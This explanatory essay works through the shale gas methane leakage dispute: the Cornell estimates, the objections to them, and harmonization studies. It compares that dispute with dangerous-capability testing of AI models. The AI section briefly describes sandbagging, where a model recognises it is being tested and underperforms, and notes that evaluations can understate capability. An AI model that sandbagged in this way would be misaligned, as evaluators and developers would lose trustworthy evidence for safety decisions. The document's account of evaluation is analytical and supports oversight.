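# How the shale gas methane dispute was judged, and what it suggests for disagreements over dangerous AI capabilities

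## The two kinds of estimate and why they are compared

In the shale gas methane dispute, scientists disagree about how much natural gas escapes into the air between the shale rock and the customer, and whether the escaping gas cancels gas's climate advantage over coal. The dispute began in April 2011, when Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea, three researchers at Cornell University, published *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations* in the journal *Climatic Change*. They estimated that 3.6% to 7.9% of the methane a shale gas well produces over its lifetime reaches the atmosphere. By their figures, the greenhouse gas footprint of shale gas is comparable to that of coal over 100 years, but at least 20% greater, and perhaps more than twice as great, over 20 years.

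Most later studies put the footprint at about half of coal's, and many people thought their agreement settled the question. Then researchers measured methane in the field, from aircraft and from satellites, and found that the official figures behind many of those studies were too low. AI developers and governments now face what looks like a similar problem. Testers may disagree about whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon, and somebody has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

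### Shale gas as a bridge fuel

Natural gas is mostly methane, and burning it releases less carbon dioxide than burning coal for the same amount of energy. Supporters of gas therefore called it a "bridge fuel". They argued that an economy cannot give up fossil fuels immediately, so it should replace coal and oil with gas for a few decades to reduce emissions while cleaner sources grow. This would take a great deal of gas, and in the United States shale seemed able to supply it. The Department of Energy expected shale's share of domestic gas production to rise from 16% in 2009 to 45% in 2035.

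Shale holds plenty of gas, but the gas is so dispersed that older methods could not extract it at a profit. Two techniques changed that, and Howarth (2011), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Shale Gas*, dated their use to the previous 4 to 13 years. Horizontal drilling runs the well along the layer of rock instead of across it. In hydraulic fracturing, crews then force large volumes of water into the shale under pressure, which cracks the rock and lets the gas flow. Over the next days or weeks, much of the water comes back up the well with large quantities of methane, which goes into the air unless the crew captures it or burns it off. Conventional wells have no such stage, which is the main reason the Cornell group estimated a lower loss for them, 1.7% to 6.0% of lifetime production.

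Combustion is only part of the footprint, as Howarth (2011) had warned in January in *Assessment of the Greenhouse Gas Footprint of Natural Gas from Shale Formations*. If the April estimate was right, replacing coal with shale gas could add to warming during the decades when gas was supposed to serve as a bridge fuel. Howarth and colleagues drew that conclusion themselves, and added that they did not want anyone to use their study to defend coal or oil.

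### Why a loss of a few percent matters

A kilogram of methane traps far more heat than a kilogram of carbon dioxide, but it leaves the atmosphere much sooner. Climate scientists compare the two using the global warming potential (GWP), which is the total heating effect of a kilogram of a gas over a stated period, divided by the total for a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Methane's total grows quickly for a decade or two and then nearly stops growing, because most of the methane has gone. Carbon dioxide's total keeps growing, so methane's GWP is lower over longer periods.

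Howarth and colleagues used a GWP for methane of 105 over 20 years and 33 over 100 years, both from a 2009 modelling study that gave an uncertainty of 23% either way. Carbon-trading markets were then using 21, a 100-year value from 1995. Better science can narrow the uncertainty in each number, but the choice of period depends on how much one cares about warming in the next few decades compared with the long run.

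Burning one kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Suppose a well produces 1,000 kilograms of methane, of which 10 kilograms (1%) escape and customers burn the rest. The burning produces about 2,720 kilograms of carbon dioxide. With the Cornell group's values, the escaped methane adds the equivalent of another 330 kilograms of carbon dioxide (12%) over 100 years, or 1,050 kilograms (39%) over 20 years. If 3.6% escapes, the bottom of the group's range, the escaped methane causes about 1.4 times as much warming over 20 years as the carbon dioxide from the burned gas.

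### How analysts add up emissions

The 2011 paper was a lifecycle assessment, which is an estimate of all emissions from a product, from extraction to use, per unit of what it delivers. For gas the sum has three parts:

footprint = carbon dioxide from burning the gas + carbon dioxide from extracting and moving it + (methane lost × GWP)

Chemistry fixes the first part at about 15 grams of carbon per megajoule of heat. The second is small, at 1 to 1.5 grams. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the third, so the dispute has been mostly about methane. Measuring emissions "per unit of what it delivers" also requires choosing a unit. Howarth and colleagues used heat. An analyst interested in power stations would use electricity, which favours gas because gas plants turn more of their heat into power than coal plants do.

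The methane loss rate is the share of the gas produced that escapes into the atmosphere unburned, through leaks or deliberate venting. It is hard to interpret without knowing which production figure it is a share of. A new well may vent heavily in its first two weeks and then produce for decades, so the same vented gas can be a large share of the first month's output but a small share of the lifetime total.

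Analysts estimate a national gas industry's emissions using emission factors, because nobody meters every valve. An emission factor is a standard figure for how much one piece of equipment or one operation emits, which the analyst multiplies by the number of them. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the methane released in completing one conventional gas well at 1,040 cubic metres, and American companies completed 19,819 such wells in 2007. Multiplying the two gives about 20.6 million cubic metres for the country. The count is probably accurate, but the factor depends on the sample of wells it was derived from, and any percentage error in the factor causes the same percentage error in the total.

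The EPA's inventory, its yearly national total of greenhouse gas emissions, consists mostly of such products. For about a decade before 2011, its gas figures relied on a 1996 study that covered only the facilities of companies that volunteered. By 2010 the agency itself was calling those factors "outdated and potentially understated for some emissions sources". Factors can also be badly wrong for a single kind of site. At gas processing plants in Canada, measurements showed four times the leakage that standard factors implied.

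An inventory is a bottom-up estimate, which adds up figures for individual sources. A top-down estimate infers a region's total emissions from methane measured in the air, for instance by an aircraft flying downwind of a gas field. It includes leaks that nobody thought to list, but methane from gas wells is hard to distinguish from methane from cattle or landfills.

Studies that use different units, boundaries and GWPs cannot sensibly be compared directly. Harmonization recalculates published studies with the same units, boundaries and shared assumptions so that their results can be compared. Agreement among the separate results is called convergence, and it is taken as evidence that the shared result is right. The strength of that evidence depends on the studies' independence, the degree to which they do not share data, methods or errors. For example, ten assessments that all multiply by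 the same EPA factor will agree about that factor whether or not it is correct.

### Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers set a high bar for "severe". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No one can test for that outcome directly, so evaluators test for something closely related.

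The cheapest method is a question set. For biological weapons, OpenAI has domain experts write questions on each stage from conceiving a weapon to acquiring materials to releasing it, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. The set runs automatically on every new model. But a correct answer about a laboratory procedure doesn't show that someone could use it to make the procedure work, and OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies. When a test gives a worrying or unclear result, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, which may include expert testers or laboratory studies by outsiders.

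Agent tasks more closely resemble the dangerous act. The evaluator gives the model tools, an environment to work in and a goal, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and the model acts step by step until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Scoring is often easy because the attack either works or doesn't. The usual worry is that the model may have seen the solutions in training, which is called contamination. For this reason, OpenAI built a second set of tasks from recently disclosed flaws when it tested one model in 2026.

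In a trial with people, the evaluator typically has one group attempt a task with the AI model and a comparable group attempt it without. The difference between their results is the uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they would have had. These trials are slow and expensive, and they need a harmless task to stand in for the harmful one. They also need a baseline, and the same model can show different uplift against different baselines. For example, OpenAI defines its threshold for biological help against the tools available in 2021, while a control group recruited today will normally have today's internet.

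All three methods depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget and training an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails when given only a question may succeed when it can reason at length, use software and try fifty times. OpenAI says it approximates what a determined attacker could get by testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any one round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators can easily fall short of a model's best performance. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best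 of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

### Capability thresholds in late 2026

Evaluation results affect decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Broadly, a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical must have them while it is still in development.

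| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
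| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI has now reported a model at the upper level. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then said that OpenAI had slowed training and would revise the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

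Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set required safeguards for each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it clarified its threshold for AI research, because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster growth in AI capabilities, which Anthropic intended, or more productive researchers. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

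By then Anthropic had conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had met an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. In November it told investors that it had met the current version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because whether the threshold has been met depends on what the company was assessing.

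These are company policies, but GovAI traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act in part to frameworks of this kind.

### What the two problems share

In both cases, people need a number, or at least a verdict, about something that is hard to observe. Methane is invisible and escapes from a vast amount of scattered equipment. A model's best performance on a dangerous task can be seen only if someone tries hard enough to bring it out.

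The people making the estimates also have stakes in the answer. Gas companies had a product to sell, and the data for the 1996 factors came from the facilities of companies that agreed to take part. The Cornell researchers had a grant from the Park Foundation, a private charity, and argued openly for a conclusion about energy policy. AI developers mostly test their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A finding of Critical is expensive, as the delays to Astra showed. These stakes are a reason to have someone with different interests check the estimates, though they don't make any estimate wrong.

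The pending decision usually depends on whether the quantity is above or below some threshold. For methane, the threshold is the loss rate at which gas becomes worse for the climate than coal. A 2005 study put it at 5.6% over a 20-year horizon. Howarth and colleagues argued that a newer global warming potential for methane lowered it to between 2% and 3%. Two people could therefore agree on how much gas was leaking and still disagree about whether it was too much.

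The comparison between methane and AI is an analogy that has to be tested point by point before anyone relies on it, and there are already reasons to doubt it. A leaking valve emits the same amount whatever the inspector's skill, whereas a model's score rises with the evaluator's skill and budget. Unlike a valve, a model may also be able to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists among its research concerns "sandbagging", in which a model's performance under test differs significantly from its performance in real conditions. Finally, anyone with an aircraft and a good instrument can measure the methane that has escaped into the atmosphere. It is not clear what could provide a similar check on an AI model, short of the harm itself.

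## How the 2011 study reached its figure, and the first objections

For the 2011 paper, Howarth and colleagues collected other people's figures for gas lost at five stages between the well and the customer, and took no measurements of their own. They expressed each loss as a share of the gas a well produces over its lifetime, then added the shares up.

| Stage | Conventional gas | Shale gas | Source of the figure |
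|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the well | 0.01% | 1.9% | EPA factor (conventional); company slides and well tests (shale) |
| Routine venting and leaks at the well site | 0.3–1.9% | 0.3–1.9% | Government audit of wells on federal land |
| Liquids unloading | 0–0.26% | 0–0.26% | The same audit, from four gas basins |
| Processing | 0–0.19% | 0–0.19% | Standard EPA factor |
| Transport, storage and distribution | 1.4–3.6% | 1.4–3.6% | Russian measurements and 1996 US factors (low end); Texas accounts (high end) |
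| Total | 1.7–6.0% | 3.6–7.9% | |

Once a company has connected a well to a pipeline, it uses the same equipment whatever rock the gas came from, so the group gave shale and conventional gas the same range on every line except completion. That line adds about 1.9 percentage points to both ends of the shale range, which makes the shale total more than twice the conventional one at the low end and about 30% larger at the high end.

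### Losses that have nothing to do with shale

A typical well site has 55 to 150 connections to heaters, meters, compressors and other equipment. Many of them can leak, and some valves vent gas by design. The range for these routine losses came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the low end assumes the best available equipment. Liquids unloading clears out water that collects in wells, mostly ageing ones, and holds back the gas. Clearing it vents some gas. Not every well needs unloading, and some gas is clean enough to skip processing, so the ranges for unloading and processing both start at zero.

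Transport, storage and distribution are the largest item in the estimate. For the low end, the group relied on a 2005 study that combined leak measurements from Russian pipelines with the 1996 American emission factors for storage and local distribution. For the high end, it used statewide Texas figures for "lost and unaccounted for" gas, the difference between the volume metered at the wellhead and the volume customers buy. The difference was 2.3% in 2000 and 4.9% in 2007. The group took the mean, 3.6%, which makes up 46% of the upper total for shale gas.

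### The completion figure

Crews fracture a long well in sections, with plugs between them, and afterwards drill the plugs out. Then comes flowback, the industry's term for the return of the water and gas. Howarth and colleagues put the loss at 0.33% of lifetime production for drill-out and 1.6% for flowback. The flowback figure is an average over four basins:

| Basin | Gas during flowback (thousand cubic metres per well) | Lifetime production (million cubic metres per well) | Share |
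|---|---|---|---|
| Haynesville, Louisiana | 6,800 | 210 | 3.2% |
| Barnett, Texas | 370 | 35 | 1.1% |
| Piceance, Colorado | 710 | 55 | 1.3% |
| Uinta, Utah | 255 | 40 | 0.6% |

Only the Haynesville and the Barnett are shales. The other two are tight sandstones, which the group included because wells there emit and produce gas in a similar pattern. The group also listed a fifth basin but had no lifetime production figure for it.

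The Haynesville supplies about half of the average flowback loss, which falls from 1.6% to 1.0% without it. But removing the Haynesville also raises the drill-out loss, from 0.33% to about 0.65%. The group got 0.33% by dividing 280,000 cubic metres per well, roughly the middle of an EPA range, by 85 million cubic metres, the average lifetime production in the table. Highly productive Haynesville wells pull that average up, and without them it is about 43 million. Removing the Haynesville from both calculations therefore lowers the total completion loss only from 1.9% to about 1.6%. Howarth and colleagues had already noticed the effect on the drill-out loss. They got 0.62% using an average of 45 million cubic metres from twelve formations, and chose 0.33% as the cautious figure.

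They also warned that the flowback data were "not well documented" and that many values came from PowerPoint slides. For that reason they used the mean instead of a range. The same 1.9% went into both the low and the high estimate, so the range of 3.6% to 7.9% reflects no uncertainty about completion, the category with the poorest evidence. The low estimate assumes good equipment at the well site and no capture of gas during flowback.

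### Ten well tests in the Haynesville

Cathles, Brown and colleagues (2012) made the most detailed criticism in *A commentary on "The greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas in shale formations"*, published in the same journal. Three of the four critics were also at Cornell. They disputed the 20-year horizon and the comparison by heat instead of electricity, and also argued that completing a shale well loses about 0.2% of its lifetime production, a tenth of the 2011 figure.

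The critics thought the Haynesville number was the worst. Howarth and colleagues had taken a flow of 680,000 cubic metres a day from a scout report, a newsletter in which the information company IHS lists recent well tests, and assumed ten days of flowback. But a scout report normally gives a well's initial production rate, the highest flow it reaches once most of the water is out. During flowback the well still holds a lot of water, and until the crew removes enough of it, gas can rise only in isolated pockets. The critics' *Electronic Supplementary Material* (2012) includes production curves for Haynesville wells in which output starts near zero and peaks days to months later.

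Philip Stark, who co-wrote the scout report, objected too. *Mismeasuring Methane* (Barcella, Gross and Rajan, 2011), a report from IHS's energy consultancy, printed his letter. He wrote that only one of the ten wells in the scout report was in flowback during its test, and the scout report described that well as "producing to sales", meaning that its gas went into a pipeline. Stark also accused the Cornell group of reaching 680,000 by counting the most productive well twice, but that would give about 576,000. The midpoint between the well in flowback (396,000) and the most productive well (957,000) is 677,000, so the group probably calculated that instead. If so, the figure rests on two wells, one of them a vertical well in East Texas, far from the core of the Haynesville.

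Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea (2012) replied in *Venting and Leaking of Methane from Shale Gas Development* that most of the criticisms had little merit, and they stood by their analysis. They had already given their best answer on flow rates in the 2011 paper: the returning water brings up far more methane than could dissolve in it, so free gas must also be coming up, and basins with high initial production also had high flowback.

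The objection holds for the Haynesville. Nobody had reported 6.8 million cubic metres of flowback gas from any well there; the group got that figure by multiplying a peak rate by an assumed number of days. Using the average of all ten tests would lower the basin's share from 3.2% to 2.5%, and using the only test made during flowback would lower it to 1.9%. Both results still depend on assuming a steady flow for ten days.

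The critics took this point too far. They noticed that the group's daily flowback rate was higher than its initial production rate in every basin, which they considered physically impossible. But outside the Haynesville, the flowback volumes came from companies' reports of gas recovered, while the initial production rates came from separate sources about each basin in general. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of figures describe different wells.

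### Whether captured gas can stand in for vented gas

Those company reports came mostly from workshops of Natural Gas STAR, a voluntary EPA programme for cutting methane emissions. In them, companies advertised "green completions", in which a crew separates the gas from the returning water and sends it down a pipeline. Howarth and colleagues listed the gas volumes in these reports as "methane emitted", but the companies had caught that gas and sold it.

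The EPA had done much the same in 2010. It calculated its new emission factor of 9,175 thousand cubic feet (about 260,000 cubic metres) per completion as a simple average of four rounded numbers. Three of these were volumes of captured gas, from samples of 3, 30 and 1,064 wells. Both calculations use the Barnett and Piceance slides, so the EPA's factor can't count as independent support for the Cornell figure.

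The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the EPA to withdraw the factor. The Center for Biological Diversity and six other environmental groups (2012) defended it in a letter headed *RFC 12003*. They argued that how much gas comes up a well depends on the rock and the fracturing, not on what the crew does with the gas at the surface, so what one crew captures is a fair estimate of what another would release. Cathles, Brown and colleagues (2012) argued in *Response to Howarth et al's Reply* that finding some crews that capture the gas does not prove that all the others release it.

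Both points are right, but they are about different numbers. The methane a completion emits is the amount of gas that comes up multiplied by the share that crews vent. The slides are decent evidence of the amount but don't show the share, which Howarth and colleagues implicitly set at 100%. They wrote that capture was "not in wide use", but they made no allowance for flaring, which turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide.

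The critics' own 0.2% has the same weakness. It comes from a slide in which one company, Williams, reported capturing more than 90% of flowback gas at its Piceance wells, and it holds only if every other company did as well.

Even as evidence about the amount of gas, the slides' figures are probably too high. Susan Harvey, a consultant to the environmental groups, noted that the wells where companies don't capture the gas commonly have low flow and low pressure. The groups used this to discredit a low industry estimate, but it also means that a typical vented well releases less gas than a typical green completion captures.

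### The 85% estimate

Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea (2012) supported their reply with *Calculations and Information in Support of Table 1*, where they pointed out that the EPA had raised its assumption about how much flowback gas companies vent from about half to 85%. If the higher figure was right, the 2011 paper had overstated completion losses only slightly.

But the EPA had not measured this share either. For the earlier estimate, it assumed that companies flared all their flowback gas in Wyoming, where the law required it, and none in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma, where the law did not. Wyoming had 51% of the four states' unconventional wells, so the agency put the national share of gas flared at 51%. The later estimate comes from EPA (2011), which analyzed the costs of proposed rules for gas wells. The agency looked at which states required companies to control completion emissions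 and concluded that 15% of fractured completions would be flared or captured without a federal rule. The 15% is a share of completions, and it equals the share of gas only if wells in regulated states release as much gas as wells elsewhere.

Both estimates are based on the assumption that companies control their emissions only where a state requires it. The Barnett slide contradicts this, because Devon Energy captured the gas from those 30 wells in Texas, where, according to the EPA itself, no rule required even flaring.

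The industry provided better evidence that capture was uncommon. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas trade association, told the EPA that about 300 sets of green-completion equipment existed, enough for at most 4,000 completions a year. Companies were drilling more than 27,000 gas wells a year, by the environmental groups' count. Not all of those needed fracturing, but the equipment could not have covered most of the ones that did. The equipment count doesn't show how much of the uncaptured gas was flared, though, so the vented share could still have been anywhere from small to large.

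The table shows how much this matters, keeping the 2011 paper's other lines and applying each share to both flowback and drill-out gas.

| Share of completion gas vented | Who used it | Completion loss | Total for shale gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Howarth and colleagues, 2011 | 1.9% | 3.6–7.9% |
| 85% | EPA, 2011 | 1.6% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 49% | EPA, 2010 | 0.9% | 2.6–6.9% |
| 10% | Cathles and colleagues, 2012 | 0.2% | 1.9–6.1% |

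The low end falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom row. The high end stays above 6% throughout because most of it comes from pipelines and routine leaks.

### Money and fire

The critics also argued that no sensible company would vent gas on this scale. The Haynesville figure implies that each well vented about $1 million of gas. Mixed with air to a concentration of 5%, which can explode, that gas would cover a square mile to a height of 176 feet. Barcella and colleagues added that fires at well sites are rare, so releases of this size can't be routine.

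These arguments are strong against the Haynesville number but much weaker against the others. The Uinta figure is 27 times smaller, and at the $4 per thousand cubic feet that the EPA assumed, the gas was worth about $36,000. The EPA estimated that a green completion cost $33,237 and that an average well would earn this back with only $2,173 to spare. Companies' cost estimates were mostly lower, between about $8,700 and $14,400 in the examples the environmental groups collected, which makes capture look clearly profitable.

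But capturing the gas requires a pipeline, and Howarth and colleagues had pointed out that newly developed areas often don't have one when the crew completes the well. The critics answered that the crew can flare the gas instead, and that companies did so. Companies have no financial reason to flare, since by the EPA's figures it costs $3,523 a well and earns nothing, but safety and some state laws give them reason to. Still, Barcella and colleagues conceded that venting had been common a decade earlier, and that a few operators still did it, mainly to save on equipment rental.

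Neither side had good evidence about what companies usually did. In their reply, Howarth and colleagues quoted a Shell engineer as saying that the company never flares during completions in its Pennsylvania operations, and they took this as a sign of venting. Shell told the critics that the engineer had answered a different question, and that the company did not *routinely* flare because it usually sent the gas to a pipeline.

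### The missing gas in Texas

The most damaging objection to the upper estimate concerns the Texas figures for missing gas and has little to do with fracturing. In their rejoinder, Cathles and colleagues went back to the article that supplied those figures. The people in it who were campaigning over the missing gas thought that pipeline companies were taking it without paying, not that it had leaked.

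Howarth and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2011. They acknowledged theft, but argued that errors from faulty meters, temperature changes and billing dates should be random and so should not bias the estimate. They also thought it telling that the industry had fought a proposed legal cap of 5% on unaccounted-for gas. Neither argument is convincing. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but the group had only two, and one was more than double the other. Some of the gaps also aren't random, because compressors along the pipeline burn gas as fuel and processing removes the heavier components, which shrinks the volume. A company might also oppose a cap because its gas accounting is poor, whether or not its pipes leak.

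The critics preferred the EPA's figure of 0.73% for losses in transport, storage and distribution. Using it instead of the 3.6% from Texas lowers the upper total for shale gas from 7.9% to 5.0%, a bigger change than removing completion losses. Howarth and colleagues replied that the EPA expected to revise its factors for transmission and storage. This is a fair reason to distrust 0.73%, but it isn't evidence for 3.6%.

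Cathles and colleagues also objected that the GAO's range for routine well-site losses mixed vented gas with flared gas. Both teams started from the same EPA inventory. Howarth and colleagues subtracted the EPA's completion emissions from its total for gas production and got routine losses of about 1.1%, near the middle of their range. Cathles and colleagues assumed that routine losses had stayed at 0.385%, the average of two earlier EPA studies, and attributed the rest of the increase to the completion factor they rejected.

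### The industry's own wells

In the same rejoinder, the critics cited what they considered the first real data, Devon Energy's records of 1,578 unconventional completions by eight companies. Crews had captured the gas, a practice called green completion, at 93.5% of the wells and flared it at about half of the rest, so about 3% of the wells had vented. For the wells without green completions, the compilers estimated an average release of at most 765 thousand cubic feet, or 8% of the EPA's factor. Cathles and colleagues multiplied that 8% by the 6.5% of wells without green completions and concluded that an average shale well vents about 200 times less than the EPA assumed.

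The environmental groups had already examined an earlier version of this dataset, which covered just under 1,200 wells from seven companies, and their criticisms also apply here. The companies volunteered, as in the EPA's 1996 study. The claim that more than 90% of wells nationally had green completions seems implausible, because the petroleum institute's count of equipment allowed for so few. Wells without green completions also tend to be weak, so their releases are a poor guide to what a strong well would emit if its crew vented the gas.

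The 765 figure was also a calculation. The compilers worked out the maximum flow through the opening at the top of each well, then multiplied it by the recorded hours of venting. Nobody on either side had measured the gas vented during flowback at any well. Howarth and colleagues admitted in the calculations behind their reply that both the amount of flowback gas and the share vented "remain statistically poorly known".

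Both sides wanted better data. Howarth and colleagues had called for direct measurements in 2011, and Barcella and colleagues thought better records would be the main benefit of the rules the EPA proposed that July. Under the rules, companies would have to report how long each newly completed well spent capturing, flaring and venting gas. They would also have to use green completions at most newly fractured wells, so they would be changing the disputed practice just as they began to document it.

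## Putting the studies on a common basis

Between 2011 and 2013, seven other teams published lifecycle assessments of shale gas. Unlike Howarth and colleagues, all seven found that shale gas had a smaller footprint than coal, but they disagreed about how much smaller. Most found that conventional gas had a smaller footprint than shale gas, but two found the reverse.

Some of the differences between the studies were matters of accounting. One team reported emissions per unit of heat in the fuel, another per kilowatt-hour of electricity delivered to customers, and the rest per kilowatt-hour generated. The studies also assumed different power plants, used different global warming potentials (GWPs) and counted different activities at the well. Heath, O'Donoughue and colleagues (2014), in *Harmonization of initial estimates of shale gas life cycle greenhouse gas emissions*, recalculated the results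 of all eight studies to remove such differences. One of the eight was Heath's earlier study of the Barnett shale in Texas.

### Five adjustments

Heath and colleagues adjusted the published totals wherever a study differed from a common set of assumptions, rather than building a new model of a gas well.

| Adjustment | What the studies had used | Common basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Heat in the fuel, electricity generated or electricity delivered | Grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour generated |
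| Plant efficiency | 43% to 51% | 51% |
| Methane's GWP over 100 years | 25 in seven studies, 33 in the Cornell study | 30 |
| Life stages | Some left out drilling the well or building the power plant | Add 6 g for drilling and 1.2 g for the plant |
| Well operations | Some left out liquids unloading or repeat fracturing | Add 8 g for unloading; assume companies refracture 1% of wells a year |

A gram of CO2-equivalent is the amount of any greenhouse gas that warms the climate as much as a gram of carbon dioxide over the chosen period.

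Power plant efficiency made a large difference. A plant that turns 51% of the fuel's energy into electricity burns 16% less gas per kilowatt-hour than one that turns 43%, so almost every part of the footprint shrinks by 16%. Two studies had assumed 43%, and their totals fell by 13% and 14% after all the adjustments.

Assumptions about repeat fracturing also affected the estimates. Companies sometimes fracture an old well again to revive it, and Heath and colleagues assumed that this releases as much gas as the first time. In 2011 the EPA thought companies did this to 10% of wells each year, or an average of three times in a well's 30-year life. It later cut the figure to 1%, which lowers the average number of completions per well from 4 to 1.3, counting the first.

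The 8 grams for liquids unloading came from a survey in which gas companies reported on nearly 43,000 wells to their own trade associations. The EPA had raised its estimate for unloading about tenfold in 2011. The survey's average was 93% below that, and in 2013 the agency cut its estimate to slightly below its original level. Heath and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how representative the survey was. They still added its figure to most of the studies, which made the studies somewhat less independent.

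### About half of coal

The table shows the results for shale gas, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. It lists every study except the Cornell study by lead author: Burnham, Jiang, Laurenzi, Hultman, Heath, Skone and Stephenson. Hultman's estimate covers all unconventional gas, including gas from tight sandstone and coal beds.

| Study | Published | Harmonized |
|---|---|---|
| Howarth, high case | 758 | 746 |
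| Howarth, low case | 554 | 567 |
| Burnham | 602 | 517 |
| Jiang | 488 | 497 |
| Laurenzi | 466 | 470 |
| Hultman | 529 | 460 |
| Heath | 437 | 459 |
| Skone, Barnett shale | 488 | 438 |
| Skone, Marcellus shale | 486 | 438 |
| Stephenson | 499 | 434 |

Without Hultman's broader category, the median for shale gas fell from 488 to 470, compared with 450 for conventional gas. For coal, Heath and colleagues used an earlier harmonization of 164 estimates. Its median was 980, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 940 and 1,050. They concluded that shale and conventional gas had similar footprints, about half of coal's.

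The adjustments roughly halved the range of results among the seven later studies, from 165 grams (437 to 602) to 83. But they barely brought the Cornell study closer to the others. With that study included, the range fell only from 321 grams to 312.

The Cornell figures barely moved because the adjustments nearly cancelled out. In the high case, lowering the GWP from 33 to 30 removed roughly 30 grams, and including repeat fracturing added about 20. The low case rose slightly because it had also left out liquids unloading. Differences in unit, efficiency and GWP therefore explain very little of the gap between the Cornell study and the rest. Most of it comes from the teams' different estimates of how much methane was escaping.

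A median also doesn't show how far apart the estimates are. If the Cornell high case had been 2,000 grams instead of 746, the median would still have been 470.

### The loss rate stayed as it was

Heath and colleagues chose not to harmonize the methane loss rate. They changed it indirectly, by adding or removing well operations, but otherwise kept each team's own estimates of what escaped. Measured as methane lost per unit of gas produced, the published rates ran from 0.66% to 6.2%. (The Cornell range of 3.6% to 7.9% becomes 2.8% to 6.2% in these units, because natural gas is not pure methane.)

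Their reason was that the teams had studied different gas fields, years and companies, so some of the variation was real. A field with old equipment may well leak more than one with new equipment. But they also said that some of the variation reflected how little anyone knew. If the fields really differ, the sensible summary is an average weighted by how much gas each field produces, but if the teams are guessing at the same unknown quantity, their median is only the middle guess.

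Setting one loss rate for all the studies would not have helped, because the teams disagreed mainly about that rate, and a single value would have produced agreement without new evidence. Heath and colleagues instead asked for measurements, both at individual pieces of equipment and in the atmosphere.

They also did not adjust how each study divided emissions between products. Many wells produce oil or liquid fuels as well as gas, and some teams assigned part of the emissions to those. Where teams reported the effect separately, it lowered the emissions assigned to gas by 1% to about 10%.

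Heath and colleagues tested how much three well operations could change the result: the first completion, repeat fracturing and unloading. Unloading mattered most. It adds very little for most wells, but could add about 200 grams per kilowatt-hour for a poorly run well with low production. Low production makes every one-off release count for more, because the release is spread over less gas. In their main estimates, most teams assumed that a well produces 1.4 to 3.5 billion cubic feet over its lifetime. The Cornell study used a wider range, and Hultman's gave no figure. But more than a quarter of American shale wells probably produce less than 1 billion. If such a well also needs a lot of unloading, electricity from its gas could have emissions close to those of the best coal plants.

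### A footprint worked out by hand

A short calculation shows how much depends on the loss rate. A gas plant with an efficiency of 51% burns about 127 grams of methane per kilowatt-hour and emits about 360 grams of carbon dioxide. If a share L of the gas produced escapes, only 1 − L reaches the burner, so L/(1 − L) grams escape for every gram burned. This gives

footprint = 360 g + 127 g × L/(1 − L) × GWP

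For a loss of 3.6%, L/(1 − L) is 0.037, so 4.7 grams of methane escape per kilowatt-hour. At a GWP of 30, that methane is equivalent to about 140 grams of carbon dioxide, which brings the total to about 500 grams.

| Loss rate | 100 years (GWP 30) | 20 years (GWP 82.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 450 g | 610 g |
| 3.6% | 500 g | 750 g |
| 7.9% | 690 g | 1,260 g |

The first rate comes from later measurements and is a share of national production. The other two are the ends of the Cornell range and are shares of a well's lifetime production. The 20-year GWP of 82.5 is lower than the 105 that Howarth and colleagues used but is consistent with more recent values, which *Adsorption-Based Methane Removal from Dilute Non-fossil Sources* puts above 80.

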